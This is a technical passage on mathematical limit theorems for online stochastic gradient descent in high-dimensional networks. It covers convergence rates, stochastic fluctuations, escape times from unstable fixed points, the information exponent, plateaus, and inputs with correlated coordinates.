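Here ρ is noise that averages to zero given everything that came before, and δ is a small remainder. Suppose the mean square of ρ is at most C/N^(1+2k₁), the average size of δ at most C/N^(1+k₂), and the starting error at most C/N^(k₃). If G is Lipschitz and the mean square of X stays bounded, the distance from the deterministic curve is at most a constant divided by N^k, where k is the smallest of k₁, k₂ and k₃.

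Goldt and colleagues bound the mean square of the noise by a multiple of 1/N², so k₁ = 1/2, and the remainder by a multiple of N^(−3/2), so k₂ = 1/2. Together these give a rate of 1/√N. A random start with deviations of order 1/√N would have k₃ = 1/2 and leave the rate unchanged. A tighter bound on the remainder would not improve the rate, because the noise alone limits it to 1/√N.

The method compares the real training run with two simpler processes. A companion process receives the same noise ρ as the real run but no remainder δ, and the two differ only by the sum of the remainders. The other process has no noise at all and takes small deterministic steps of size G/N. It differs from the companion by the accumulated noise and from the solution of the differential equation by about 1/N. (Goldt and colleagues print 1/N for the distance due to the noise as well. That is the order of its mean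 square, so the distance itself is of order 1/√N, and the final rate is correct.)

Veiga and colleagues found gaps in this proof, mainly that it lacks a bound on the student's squared lengths. Goldt and colleagues show that the second-layer weights stay bounded and then treat the changes of all order parameters as bounded. But the changes of R and Q also contain the fields b and h, and the variance of h is Q itself. So if a few runs developed very long weight vectors, as in the random walk, the average could be wrong even though g is bounded. Veiga and colleagues close the gap by bounding all moments of the student's squared lengths. They also replace the bounded activation function with a Lipschitz one, whose slope is bounded. Their bound for a fixed number of hidden units is again of order 1/√N when the step size is η/N.

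### Where the drift is not smooth

A Lipschitz activation function does not guarantee a Lipschitz drift, so Veiga and colleagues have to assume both. They point out that the drift of a ReLU network is not Lipschitz where two weight vectors point in the same direction. The η² term contains averages over inputs that activate both units. If the angle between the units' weight vectors is θ, these inputs make up a fraction 1/2 − θ/2π of the total. The angle is the arccosine of the normalised overlap, so its slope with respect to the overlap becomes infinite at θ = 0, as in the perceptron's error.

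This matters more for networks than for the perceptron, because a successful student unit ends up parallel to a teacher unit. Veiga and colleagues show that keeping the overlap matrix well away from such points would restore the Lipschitz property, but they call this condition unrealistic once the student's units have begun to specialise. They also prove that the drift is a Lipschitz function of the matrix square root of the overlaps, but this weaker property is not enough for their theorem.

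Smooth activation functions avoid the similar problem at zero length. An average such as E[g(√Q·z)], with z a standard Gaussian number, seems to have an infinite slope at Q = 0 because √Q does. Wang, Hu and Lu remove the difficulty by integrating by parts, which gives

d/dQ E[g(√Q·z)] = ½ · E[g″(√Q·z)].

The right side stays finite when the second derivative of g is bounded. The sign function has a jump, so this argument does not apply to the perceptron rule.

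### A limit theorem for general losses

The 2022 theorem of Ben Arous and colleagues covers on-line gradient descent on a general loss, without assuming a particular network. It allows an arbitrary step size s and any fixed number of order parameters that are smooth functions of the weights, which can include the average loss. Its two conditions need to hold only while the order parameters stay in a bounded region.

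The first is regularity at the given step size, which Ben Arous and colleagues call localizability. The gradient for one example is the gradient of the average loss plus a random part. The condition has three main requirements:

- The order parameters do not curve too sharply as functions of the weights.
- The gradient of the average loss stays bounded, and the random part has a length of at most order 1/√s.
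- The component of the random part along any direction that changes an order parameter is also at most of order 1/√s.

The last two conditions bound the eighth moment of the random part's length and the fourth moment of its components, so very rare large values cannot have a large effect.

For a student that learns from N inputs, each of order one, the random part of the gradient has length about √N. The theorem's condition on this length therefore allows the critical step size, s = η/N, but nothing much larger.

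The second condition is asymptotic closure, defined earlier, which requires the average rate of change of the order parameters to approach a function G(X). The covariance of the noise they accumulate per unit of time must also approach a function Σ(X) in the same sense. Both functions must be Lipschitz within each bounded region. Closure rules out the same concentrated weight vectors as Reents and Urbanczik's convergence condition.

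If both conditions hold and the starting values converge in distribution, the path of the order parameters converges in distribution to the solution of

dX = G(X) dt + √Σ(X) dW.

Here time t advances by s with each example, and W is Brownian motion, whose increments over separate time intervals are independent and Gaussian. When Σ is zero, the limit is an ordinary differential equation. Otherwise it is a stochastic differential equation, and the order parameters stay random however large N is.

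The proof again separates the average change from the noise. Ben Arous and colleagues stop the process when the order parameters leave a bounded region, much as Reents and Urbanczik did with their modified rule. They then show that the limiting paths are continuous and have the drift and noise of the equation above. This argument does not control the rare runs that leave every bounded region, so the theorem does not establish that averages converge. It also gives no rate of convergence.

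Gheissari and Jagannath later checked both conditions for every loss in their universality theorem, with Gaussian noise in the inputs, and wrote the drift explicitly as Gaussian averages. They note that some losses could let the weights grow without bound, but that weight decay and a stricter limit on the growth of the loss together prevent this.

### Deterministic and stochastic limits

Whether the limit is random depends on the scale at which we measure R. The noise in R comes from the random gradient's component along the teacher, which is of order one. This is far below the permitted √N, so Σ vanishes and R is deterministic in the limit. If we instead track the deviation of R from a fixed point, multiplied by √N, the noise is also multiplied by √N. It then reaches the permitted level, so Σ stays finite and the limit is random.

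The linear rule with noise of variance σ² in the teacher's outputs gives a simple example. R has a fixed point at 1. After long training, the magnified deviation y = √N(R − 1) follows

dy = −ηy dα + η√(2σ²/(2 − η)) dW.

This is an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, in which noise pushes y away from zero and the drift pulls it back. The long-run variance of y is ησ²/(2 − η), which is 1 when η = σ = 1. R is then 1 ± 0.1 in a network with 100 inputs and 1 ± 0.01 in one with 10,000.

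For the squared length Q, the corresponding limit needs an extra noise term. The factor f multiplies every component of the input, so the squared length of the gradient, f²|ξ|², varies between examples by order N. The standard form of the regularity condition excludes variations this large in the magnified Q. Ben Arous and colleagues give a longer formula for Σ that applies without this requirement. Its additional terms account for the noise from η²f² that the Fokker–Planck equation left out.

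An error of order 1/√N in the average update disappears from the deterministic equations, but multiplying by √N turns it into a finite drift. Stochastic limits can therefore depend on details of the input distribution that don't affect the deterministic limits.

### Step sizes below and above the critical one

If the regularity condition holds for one step size s, it also holds for every smaller one. If s is of smaller order than that, the effect of the squared step and the noise Σ both vanish. Ben Arous and colleagues conclude that these two terms can remain at only one scaling of s with N, the critical one, and they call smaller steps subcritical.

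For larger steps, Ben Arous and colleagues state that a limit may not exist on their time scale, in which a unit of time contains 1/s examples. Veiga and colleagues obtain a limit by putting fewer examples in each unit of time. Their bound for a fixed number of hidden units is proportional to the square root of the larger of s and s²N, and a unit of time contains the inverse of that larger number of examples. With N = 10,000, the critical step is about 10⁻⁴. A step of 10⁻³ gives s²N = 0.01, so a unit of time contains 100 examples. The overlaps still follow deterministic equations in the limit as long as s is much smaller than 1/√N, but those equations contain only the noise term. The student's weight vectors grow longer while their overlap with the teacher stays at its starting value, so the student learns nothing on this time scale.

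The theorems differ as follows. "Fixed time" means any time span that stays the same as N grows.

| Theorem | Inputs | Activation or rule | Step size | Time span | Convergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reents and Urbanczik | Independent draws that satisfy the conditions | Lipschitz drift near the curve | η/N, may vary with α | Fixed α | Mean square; only in probability without the growth condition |
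| Goldt and colleagues | Gaussian | Two layers; g and two derivatives bounded | η/N | Fixed α | Average distance of order 1/√N |
| Veiga and colleagues | Gaussian | Two layers; Lipschitz g and drift | Well below 1/√N | Fixed time on a clock set by s | Average distance, with a rate that depends on s |
| Ben Arous and colleagues | Any that satisfy the two conditions | Differentiable loss; drift Lipschitz in bounded regions | Up to the critical size | Fixed multiple of 1/s examples | Whole path in distribution, no rate |

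When the limit is deterministic and the starting values converge to fixed numbers, convergence in distribution of the whole path means that the largest deviation from the limit over the time span goes to zero in probability. The bounds on the average distance apply to each moment separately, so they do not directly rule out a large deviation at some unpredictable moment. They do, however, give a rate of convergence and control averages over runs.

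## Unstable starting points, where small fluctuations grow

At any fixed learning time, a large enough network stays close to the deterministic curve. But if the curve starts exactly at an unstable fixed point, it stays there forever, while a real network eventually leaves. Random starting weights often put the curve at such a point.

If the student's N starting weights are independent random numbers with variance 1/N, its initial overlap R with the teacher has a standard deviation of 1/√N, which is 0.01 for N = 10⁴ and 0.001 for N = 10⁶. In the limit of large N, training starts at R = 0.

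Starting at R = 0 causes no problem for the perceptron rule, because the average update still raises R. In phase retrieval, the teacher's output is b² and the student's is h². The student's output stays the same when w changes to −w, so the average update of R changes sign with R and must be zero at R = 0. The limiting equations therefore keep R at zero forever, but a student in a finite network can still align with the teacher. This is consistent with the theorems, because at any fixed α, R is still close to zero in a large enough network, and the learning time at which it leaves zero grows with N.

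### The escape time

Close to an unstable fixed point at R = 0, the average update is proportional to R, so dR/dα = gR with a growth rate g. An initial overlap R(0) grows to R(0)·e^(gα). It reaches a fixed level r, such as half its final size, when α = (1/g)·ln(r/|R(0)|). Writing the random start as R(0) = z/√N, with z a standard Gaussian number, gives

escape time = (ln N)/(2g) + (1/g)·ln(r/|z|).

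The first term is the same for every run. The second is random, but its distribution does not depend on N. The standard deviation of ln|z| is π/√8, about 1.11. Growth slows as R approaches its final value, which adds another constant.

| N | (ln N)/(2g) | Standard deviation between runs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 4.6/g | 1.1/g | 24% |
| 10⁶ | 6.9/g | 1.1/g | 16% |

A network with 100 times as many inputs needs only 1.5 times the learning time to escape, which is 150 times as many examples.

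The examples also add noise during the escape. The magnified overlap m = √N·R follows

dm = g·m dα + s dW,

where W is Brownian motion and s the strength of the noise. Multiplying by e^(−gα) removes the growth, and what remains is m(0) plus a sum of noise terms with shrinking weights, because noise that arrives later has less time to grow. As α increases, this sum settles at a Gaussian number Z with variance

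Var m(0) + s²/(2g).

After a few multiples of 1/g, the run therefore looks like a noiseless run started from Z/√N. The escape time formula still holds, with Z in place of z.

The escape time is self-averaging, since the ratio of its standard deviation to its mean goes to zero as N grows. But this ratio falls slowly, like 2.2/ln N instead of 1/√N, and would reach 1 percent only at about N = 10⁹⁶.

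The learning curve does not self-average around the escape. At α = (ln N)/(2g) + c, for any constant c, some runs have learned and others have not, however large N is. Apart from the sign of R, all runs follow the same curve, shifted in time by different amounts, so averaging over them gives a curve that rises more gradually than that of any single run.

### A signal hidden in random matrices

Ben Arous and colleagues work out an example in which both the start and the noise matter. Each example is an N × N matrix with entries

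Y_ij = λB_iB_j + noise,

where B is an unknown vector of length one, λ is the strength of the signal, and the noise terms are independent standard Gaussian numbers. The student estimates B by a vector w, using gradient descent on the squared difference between Y and the matrix with entries w_iw_j. With step size 1/N, the limiting equations are

dR/dα = 4R(λ − Q),

dq/dα = −8Q(q − 1),

where q = Q − R² is the squared length of the part of w perpendicular to B. Random weights with variance 1/N start at R = 0 and q = 1, which is a fixed point.

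Near this point the signal amplifies R at a rate of 4λ, and the term that limits the length of w shrinks it at a rate of 4. The noise in one gradient has a component along B with variance 8. The magnified overlap therefore follows

dm = 4(λ − 1)m dα + 2√2 dW.

When λ < 1, the drift pulls m back to zero, and the long-run variance of m is 1/(1 − λ). With λ = 0.8 and N = 1500, R fluctuates around zero with a standard deviation of 0.06, and the student learns nothing on this time scale. When λ > 1, the drift pushes m away from zero. The value λ = 1 was already known as the threshold for estimating B in this model.

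Since q stays at 1, the equation for the escaping overlap becomes dR/dα = 4R(λ − 1 − R²), and R converges to ±√(λ − 1), which is about ±0.45 for λ = 1.2. The loss is the same for w and −w, so both signs are equally likely. At late times R² self-averages but R does not, and the mean of R over all runs is zero.

For this model we can solve the equation with the noise included. With λ = 1.2, R² reaches half its final value at α = 4.4 ± 1.4 for N = 10⁴ and at 7.3 ± 1.4 for N = 10⁶. This calculation joins the random equation near R = 0 to the deterministic one further out. Ben Arous and colleagues expect that a proof could connect the two equations through a sequence of intermediate scales and show that escape takes about N ln N examples, but they do not carry it out.

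The variance of Z is 1 + 1/(λ − 1). For λ = 1.2 this is 6, of which only 1 comes from the starting weights. The examples seen early in training therefore affect the final sign more than the starting weights do, and R keeps its initial sign in only 63 percent of runs, compared with 90 percent for λ = 10.

If each example has three indices instead of two, with the signal λB_iB_jB_k, the signal's contribution to the drift is proportional to R². This is negligible near zero, so R = 0 attracts the student at every fixed λ. With λ = 4, R = 1 is also a stable fixed point, but only runs that start above R = 0.30 reach it, and runs that start below that lose their overlap. This threshold comes from the η² term and disappears as the learning rate goes to zero.

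### The information exponent

These examples differ in how the average update depends on R when R is small. Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020), in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, classified problems by this dependence. They fix the lengths of student and teacher at one, so the average loss is a function φ(R) of the overlap alone. The information exponent k is the order of the first nonzero derivative of φ at R = 0. That derivative has to be negative so that a larger overlap lowers the loss.

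For a single-layer student and teacher with the same activation function f and Gaussian inputs, f determines k. We expand f in the Hermite polynomials 1, x, x² − 1, x³ − 3x and so on, which are uncorrelated with one another when x is Gaussian. If a_j is the coefficient of the degree-j polynomial, scaled to variance one, the average squared difference between the outputs is a constant minus 2Σ_j a_j²R^j. The exponent k is therefore the lowest nonzero degree that appears in the expansion. A small change in f can change k a lot. For example, x³ − 3x has k = 3, but x³ has k = 1 because it equals (x³ − 3x) + 3x.

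The average update near R = 0 is proportional to R^(k−1). For k = 1 it does not vanish at R = 0, for k = 2 it gives exponential growth, and for larger k it is much weaker. The number of examples required also depends on the noise, which limits the step size. A rough calculation for k ≥ 3 with step size δ/N goes as follows:

- After αN examples, the random parts of the updates have changed R by about δ√(α/N). To keep this below the initial overlap of 1/√N, δ must be at most about 1/√α.
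- The drift δR^(k−1) needs a learning time of about N^((k−2)/2)/δ to lift R from 1/√N to a fixed level.
- Setting δ = 1/√α in the second condition gives α of order N^(k−2), or N^(k−1) examples.

| k | Example of f | Examples needed | For N = 10⁴, without constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x³ | N | 10⁴ |
| 2 | x² | N ln N | 9 × 10⁴ |
| 3 | x³ − 3x | N² | 10⁸ |
| 4 | x⁴ − 6x² + 3 | N³ | 10¹² |

Ben Arous and colleagues prove that with far fewer examples than this, R stays close to zero throughout training. For k ≥ 3, this lower bound assumes a step size no larger than in the calculation. They also prove that R approaches 1 if the number of examples is much larger than N for k = 1, N(ln N)² for k = 2 and N^(k−1)(ln N)² for larger k. This proof assumes that the initial overlap is positive, which has probability one half, and that the loss keeps falling as R rises from 0 to 1.

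Once R has reached any fixed level, such as 0.1, the rest of the training takes at most a constant times N examples. For k ≥ 2, training therefore uses almost all of its examples to reach that level. The limiting equations predict no change in R during this first phase, but they describe the run well afterwards.

### Phase retrieval with a free length

*Limit Theorems for Stochastic Gradient Descent in High-Dimensional Single-Layer Networks* (Rangriz, 2025) studies the same networks with step size η/N and lets the student's length vary. If k is at least 2, the limiting equations keep R at zero while Q changes. Once Q has settled, m follows an equation with linear drift and constant noise.

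If k is at least 3, the drift always pulls m back to zero. At the stationary length, gradient descent shortens w as fast as the η² term lengthens it. Near R = 0, the gradient shortens the small component along the teacher at the same relative rate as the rest, but the η² term adds no average overlap to offset this. Escape therefore requires steps smaller than η/N and many more examples.

For k = 2 the drift can have either sign, and phase retrieval shows both. With noise of variance σ² in the teacher's outputs, the limiting equations near R = 0 are

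drift of m = 12η(1 − Q)·m,

dQ/dα = −8ηQ(3Q − 1) + 16η²Q(15Q² − 6Q + 3 + σ²).

The student escapes if Q settles below 1. For very small η, Q settles at 1/3, where the growth rate is 8η. With η = 0.05 and no output noise, Q settles at 0.44 and the growth rate is 0.33. The leading term of the escape time is then 13.8 for N = 10⁴ and 20.7 for N = 10⁶. If η exceeds 0.090, the η² term outweighs the other terms at every length and Q grows without bound.

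The drift pulls m back instead only if the output noise has a variance above 4, which is twice the variance of the teacher's own output, and η lies in a narrow range. At σ² = 9, this range is 0.048 to 0.049.

The learning rate also determines how much of the randomness in escape time comes from the initial overlap. The drift is proportional to η and the variance of the noise to η², so the noise adds an amount of order η to the variance of Z. In phase retrieval without output noise, for runs that start at the stationary length, the noise accounts for 37 percent of this variance at η = 0.05 and 10 percent at η = 0.01. So when η is small, we can predict when an individual run escapes by starting the deterministic equations from its actual overlap instead of from zero.

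### Plateaus in networks with hidden units

Bocchi, Regimbeau and colleagues (2026), in *Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks*, used this approach for a generalisation of phase retrieval. The student averages the squared fields of K hidden units, and the teacher averages those of M units with perpendicular weight vectors. In simulations with N = 10⁴, K = 6, M = 3 and η = 0.01, they started the deterministic equations from the same random overlaps as the simulated networks. The average of ten runs from these overlaps closely followed the solution, including during the escape.

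Training first adjusts the lengths of the student's vectors until each squared length is K/(K + 2). This lowers the error without aligning the vectors with the teacher. On the plateau that follows, every student-teacher overlap grows exponentially and independently of the others, at a rate of 8η/(KM) for small η.

Extra student units might be expected to speed up the escape, because each is another chance of a good start. But the fastest learning rate in numerical solutions grows in proportion to K, which cancels the K in the growth rate. With η proportional to K and time measured by τ = ηα/K, Bocchi and colleagues find that the average relative drop in the error is

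(4/N)·(e^(16τ/M) − 1)/(1 + 2/M − K/(K + 2)).

The teacher's width M sets the time scale, and the student's width K affects only the prefactor. For M = 3 and N = 10⁴, extending this formula to a drop of one half gives τ = 1.35 for K = 3 and τ = 1.32 for K = 6, so doubling the student's width shortens the time by about 2 percent. Raising N to 10⁶ adds 0.86 to τ.

The tiny initial overlaps also determine which solution the student finds. Rotating the student's K weight vectors among themselves leaves its output unchanged, so for K > 1 the solutions with zero error form a continuous family. Bocchi and colleagues show that, for small learning rates, the student reaches the solution closest to its starting weights. If ρ is the matrix of initial student-teacher overlaps, the final overlaps are proportional to ρ(ρᵀρ)^(−1/2). This expression does not depend on the scale of ρ, so initial overlaps of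 order 1/√N determine final overlaps of order one. The final error is zero in every run, but the final overlaps vary randomly between runs for every N. For K = M = 1, the formula reduces to the sign of the initial overlap.

In the soft committee machines of Saad and Solla, training starts away from the unstable fixed point and then reaches it. The error first falls as all student units learn what the teacher's units have in common, then plateaus. Kinzel attributes the plateau to a fixed point that attracts the order parameters from almost all directions and repels them weakly in one or a few. For three hidden units and η = 1, the order-parameter equations have at least ten fixed points.

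According to the summary of earlier work in *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* (Zhou, Barbier and Goldt, 2026), every student unit has the same overlap with every teacher unit at the fixed point that causes the plateau. To improve further, the student units must specialise, which requires small differences between them to grow first. These differences play the same role as R in phase retrieval. They are of order 1/√N after a random start, so the length of the plateau also contains a term (ln N)/(2g), where g is their growth rate.

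*On-line learning dynamics of ReLU neural networks using statistical physics techniques* (2019) gives an example in which the student and teacher networks have two ReLU units each. Each student unit starts with an overlap of 0.001 with one teacher unit and zero with the other. All four overlaps rise to about 0.52 and stay on this plateau for a long time before the units specialise. An initial difference of 0.001 is typical of random weights with a million inputs. If the difference were exactly zero, the solution of the deterministic equations would never leave the plateau.

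Kinzel wrote in 1997 that such plateaus also occur in applications, but *Data-Dependence of Plateau Phenomenon in Learning with Neural Network* (2020) describes them as seldom observed in practice and relates this difference between the models and practice to the covariances of real inputs.

### Failures that the starting weights decide

Some order parameters are random at initialization and stay random as N grows. A trained second-layer weight is an example, because its initial value is a single random number rather than a sum of many small contributions. The deterministic equations then start from a random point, and different starting points can lead to different outcomes.

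Ben Arous and colleagues (2022) found this in a simple classification task. The inputs form two clusters centred at +μ and −μ, where μ is a unit vector. The student has two ReLU units with weight vectors w₁ and w₂ and second-layer weights v₁ and v₂. All four are trained on cross-entropy with weight decay. Seven order parameters describe the student: v₁, v₂, the overlaps of w₁ and w₂ with μ, and the three scalar products among the parts of w₁ and w₂ perpendicular to μ, including each part's product with itself.

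When the clusters are narrow, a unit with positive v turns towards +μ and a unit with negative v towards −μ. The student needs one of each, but if v₁ and v₂ start as independent Gaussian numbers, they have the same sign with probability 1/2. In that case both units respond to the same cluster, so the student cannot recognise the other cluster and misclassifies half of the inputs. This happened in about half of 500 simulated runs with N = 500.

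The failed runs end near a quarter-circle of unstable fixed points, on which v₁² + v₂² has a fixed value. Unlike the unstable points in the earlier examples, these do not lead to an escape after a time of order ln N. In the limit of vanishing cluster width, the remaining noise moves the second-layer weights only along the line through the origin, so neither weight changes sign. With wider clusters the student can escape, but this takes much longer than the initial training.

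Repeating a run with the same starting weights but new examples would distinguish this kind of randomness from amplified noise. Practically every repetition would end the same way in the two-cluster task, but repetitions could end with opposite signs in the matrix example with λ = 1.2.

The second task of Ben Arous and colleagues combines the two kinds. It is the four-cluster problem mentioned earlier, a version of the exclusive-or (XOR) problem. The clusters are narrow, with centres at ±μ in one class and ±ν in the other, where μ and ν are perpendicular. Four hidden units are enough to solve it, but a student with four and random Gaussian starting weights fails with probability 29/32, or about 91 percent.

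We can obtain this number by counting. A unit with positive v ends up at +μ or −μ, and one with negative v at +ν or −ν. Success requires one unit at each centre:

- Two of the four second-layer weights must be positive and two negative, which has probability 3/8.
- The two positive units must choose different centres, and so must the two negative ones. Each has probability 1/2.

The signs of v are random order parameters from the start, but the choice between +μ and −μ depends on overlaps of order 1/√N. If all overlaps with μ are exactly zero, reflecting the inputs along μ leaves the problem unchanged, so the average update keeps these overlaps at zero. For clusters of any positive width, small fluctuations therefore have to determine the choice, because the limiting equations cannot.

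More hidden units improve the odds. With K units, each choosing one of the four centres at random, the probability that every centre gets at least one unit is

1 − 4(3/4)^K + 6(1/2)^K − 4(1/4)^K,

which equals the sum given by Ben Arous and colleagues. It is 9 percent for K = 4, 62 percent for K = 8 and 96 percent for K = 16. They regard this as a rigorous example of the "lottery ticket hypothesis", according to which large networks succeed because they are more likely to contain a small part with lucky starting weights.

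### Fluctuations that depend on the third moment

Near a fixed point, the fluctuations can depend on the input distribution even when the deterministic equations do not. Gheissari and Jagannath prove this for a single-layer student and teacher with activation f(x) = x³ + x² − 3x. All teacher weights equal ρ/√N, so the teacher has length ρ, and the step size is η/N. The input components have mean zero, variance one and a nonzero third moment μ₃. For example, a component that equals 2 with probability 1/5 and −1/2 with probability 4/5 has μ₃ = 1.5.

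The average update of R contains the average of h²b. For Gaussian inputs with mean zero, this average is zero. In general it equals

μ₃·Σ_i w_i²B_i = μ₃ρQ/√N.

It vanishes as N grows, so the deterministic equations do not contain it. Multiplying R by √N cancels the factor 1/√N, and m then has a constant drift proportional to μ₃ that is absent for Gaussian inputs. For small ρ, adding up all contributions of this order gives an extra drift of ημ₃ρ(18Q − 60Q²) near R = 0. (Gheissari and Jagannath print only the first term. The second comes from the average of h⁴b, which is also of order 1/√N. It matters little for small η, when the stationary Q is small, and the two terms cancel only at Q = 0.3.)

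When the inputs have a nonzero third moment and the fixed point is unstable, a constant drift κ in the equation for m shifts the mean of Z from zero to κ/g. One sign of the final overlap is then more likely than the other, however large the network is. Inputs of ±1 have a third moment of zero, so they do not produce this drift.

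## Inputs with correlated or dependent coordinates

Most of the results so far assume that an input's coordinates are independent and have equal variance. The pixels of a photograph have neither property. For such inputs, any of the three claims can fail, but they rarely all fail together. If the inputs are Gaussian with unequal variances, the equations for the overlaps no longer close, and if the variances decay fast enough, the fluctuations need not vanish. Non-Gaussian dependence between coordinates can produce non-Gaussian fields, although the overlaps may still follow deterministic equations.

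### Unequal variances

Suppose the inputs are Gaussian with mean zero and covariance matrix C. If we take the eigenvectors of C as coordinate axes, the coordinates become independent, and their variances are the eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_N. Correlated Gaussian coordinates and unequal variances are therefore the same problem. The fields h and b remain exactly Gaussian at every N, but R and Q no longer give their covariances. For that we need overlaps weighted by powers of C:

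R_e = w·CᵉB, Q_e = w·Cᵉw, T_e = B·CᵉB, for e = 0, 1, 2, …

Level 0 contains the ordinary overlaps R and Q. Level 1 contains the covariances of the fields and so determines the error.

For the linear rule f = b − h, the equations for level 0 are

dR₀/dα = η(T₁ − R₁),

dQ₀/dα = 2η(R₁ − Q₁) + η²μ₁(T₁ − 2R₁ + Q₁),

where μ_k is the average of λ_iᵏ over all N eigenvalues. The right-hand sides contain level 1, whose own equations are

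dR₁/dα = η(T₂ − R₂),

dQ₁/dα = 2η(R₂ − Q₂) + η²μ₂(T₁ − 2R₁ + Q₁).

The equation for R₁ involves level 2 because one example changes R₁ in proportion to f·(B·Cξ), and the covariance of B·Cξ with the student's field is w·C²B. The equation for level 2 involves level 3 in the same way, and so on.

R and Q are not enough to determine how the student's length changes. Suppose half of the eigenvalues are 1.8 and the other half are 0.2, and a teacher of length one is spread equally over both halves. Take two students of length one, both perpendicular to the teacher, with one entirely in the high-variance half and the other in the low-variance half. Both have R = 0 and Q = 1, but Q₁ is 1.8 for the first and 0.2 for the second. At η = 0.5, the first student's squared length falls at a rate of 1.1, while the second's rises at a rate of 0.1.

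Yoshida and Okada derived the hierarchy for two-layer networks in *Data-Dependence of Plateau Phenomenon in Learning with Neural Network*. They found that the rate of change at level e depends only on the second-layer weights and on levels 1 and e + 1. If C has a finite number d of distinct eigenvalues, levels 0 to d − 1 form a closed system. In the example with eigenvalues 1.8 and 0.2, (C − 1.8)(C − 0.2) = 0, so C² = 2C − 0.36 and R₂ = 2R₁ − 0.36R₀. Levels 0 and 1 then form a closed system of four equations.

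Yoshida and Okada tested this with eigenvalues 0.4, 1.2 and 1.6 and two hidden units in both student and teacher. The closed system has 21 changing overlaps, compared with 7 when the variances are equal. Its solution agreed closely with a simulated network that started from the same overlaps. But if all N eigenvalues differ, the hierarchy ends only after N levels, and there are at least as many order parameters as the weights they were meant to replace.

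### One pair of equations for each eigenvector

Collins-Woodfin, Paquette and colleagues (2023), in *Hitting the High-Dimensional Notes*, accept a long list of equations and instead follow the student along each eigenvector u_i of C. For one student and one teacher vector, the variables are

r_i = N(w·u_i)(B·u_i) and q_i = N(w·u_i)².

Let c_h and c_b be the average slopes of f with respect to h and b, and let t_i = N(B·u_i)². Integration by parts for Gaussian inputs then gives

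dr_i/dα = ηλ_i(c_h r_i + c_b t_i),

dq_i/dα = 2ηλ_i(c_h q_i + c_b r_i) + η²λ_i E[f²].

The slopes and E[f²] depend only on level 1, which consists of weighted averages such as R₁ = (1/N)Σλ_i r_i, so the 2N equations are closed. Multiplying them by λ_iᵉ and averaging over i recovers the hierarchy for a general rule.

In a real training run, each q_i remains random for every N, like the single weights under the Hebbian rule, so the run does not follow all of these curves. Only quantities that combine many eigenvectors, such as the error, become deterministic. Collins-Woodfin and colleagues prove this for centred Gaussian inputs and step size η/N, with a failure probability that vanishes faster than any power of 1/N. The theorem requires the largest eigenvalue and the initial lengths of the weight vectors to stay bounded as N grows, and the average loss to meet smoothness conditions. In their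 logistic-regression example, the band containing 80 percent of ten runs narrows around the predicted curve as N increases.

The proof encodes the whole hierarchy in one function, the resolvent w·(C − z)⁻¹w, where z is a complex number. Expanding it in powers of 1/z gives the overlaps Q₀, Q₁, Q₂ and so on as coefficients, up to sign. Collins-Woodfin and Seroussi (2025), in *Exact Dynamics of Multi-class Stochastic Gradient Descent*, extend the method to several classes and explain that a finite list of numbers is not enough for covariances such as power laws.

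Another option is to truncate the hierarchy. Under the linear rule, the differences D_e = T_e − R_e satisfy dD_e/dα = −ηD_{e+1}, so keeping M levels and setting the next one to zero reproduces the first M terms of a Taylor series in α. The error is at most of order x^M/M!, where x = ηλ_max·α and λ_max is the largest eigenvalue. With ten levels, x^M/M! is 0.0003 at x = 2 but about 2,800 at x = 10, so truncation works very well for a limited time and then fails badly unless we add more levels.

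*High-Dimensional Learning Dynamics of Attention-Indexed Models* (2026) finds another infinite hierarchy, this time in a model of attention, the mechanism by which many language models combine information from different positions in a text. It gives an example in which no finite system of differential equations with a continuous dependence on the starting point reproduces every trajectory. Truncating the hierarchy still gives an exponentially small error, and in simulations with two positions the agreement improves as more levels are kept.

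*An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (Patel, Confavreux and colleagues, 2026) uses a cruder approximation. Its student sees inputs through a projection that is learned from a finite data set and does not line up exactly with the directions that carry the signal. Products of this projection and the one onto those directions keep generating new overlaps. The paper replaces each higher product with its least-squares approximation by the lower ones, which leaves four order parameters. The resulting curves match simulations with 1000 inputs, but no proof bounds the approximation error.

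### Variance concentrated in a few directions

So far only closure has failed. Whether fluctuations vanish depends on how many directions carry the variance. A useful measure is the effective dimension

N_eff = (Σλ_i)²/Σλ_i².

N_eff equals N if all eigenvalues are the same, and k if k of them are equal and the rest are zero. If the eigenvalues average 1 and none exceeds c, then N_eff is at least N/c.

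For the power law λ_i = i⁻², the sums Σλ_i and Σλ_i² converge to π²/6 and π⁴/90, so N_eff approaches (π⁴/36)/(π⁴/90) = 2.5. For λ_i = i^(−1/2), the sums grow as 2√N and ln N, so N_eff grows roughly as 4N/ln N. "Power law" can also mean λ_i = (i/N)^1.2, which Collins-Woodfin and Seroussi use in some simulations. Many of these eigenvalues are small, but a fixed fraction are not, and N_eff is about 0.7N.

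| Eigenvalues | N = 1,000 | N = 10,000 | N = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| i^(−1/2) | 510 | 4,028 | 277,500 |
| i⁻² | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| (i/N)^1.2 | 703 | 7,025 | 702,500 |

The noisy linear rule shows how N_eff enters the fluctuations. After long training with a small step size, the weight errors along the eigenvectors are still independent Gaussian numbers of equal variance. The error is half the sum of their squares, weighted by λ_i, so its relative standard deviation is

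√(2Σλ_i²)/Σλ_i = √(2/N_eff).

For equal variances, this is the earlier result √(2/N). With 10,000 inputs, the scatter is 1.4 percent for equal variances, 2.2 percent for λ_i = i^(−1/2) and 89 percent for λ_i = i⁻². In the last case, adding inputs does not reduce the scatter. Reducing the step size reduces the remaining error but not its relative scatter.

Whether the overlaps become deterministic during training depends on the step size. The linear rule is stable only for steps up to about 1/Σλ_i, where λ_i is the input variance along direction i. If all the variances are one, the critical step size is of order 1/N. If λ_i = i⁻², the sum is about 1.6 for any large N, so the step can be much larger. With a step near this larger limit, the student learns the leading direction from a handful of examples, too few for their noise to average out.

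With a step size of η/N instead, the theorem of Collins-Woodfin and colleagues applies, because the largest eigenvalue is 1. The overlaps are then deterministic, but only because the steps are so small. The η² term also vanishes because μ₁ tends to zero, which leaves gradient descent on the average loss, as in a network of fixed size.

Braun, Loureiro and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Escape, Slow Convergence*, studied phase retrieval with λ_i proportional to i^(−a), for a > 1, and eigenvalues that sum to one. They analysed gradient flow on the average loss. With T₁ = 1 and t for the time, the hierarchy is

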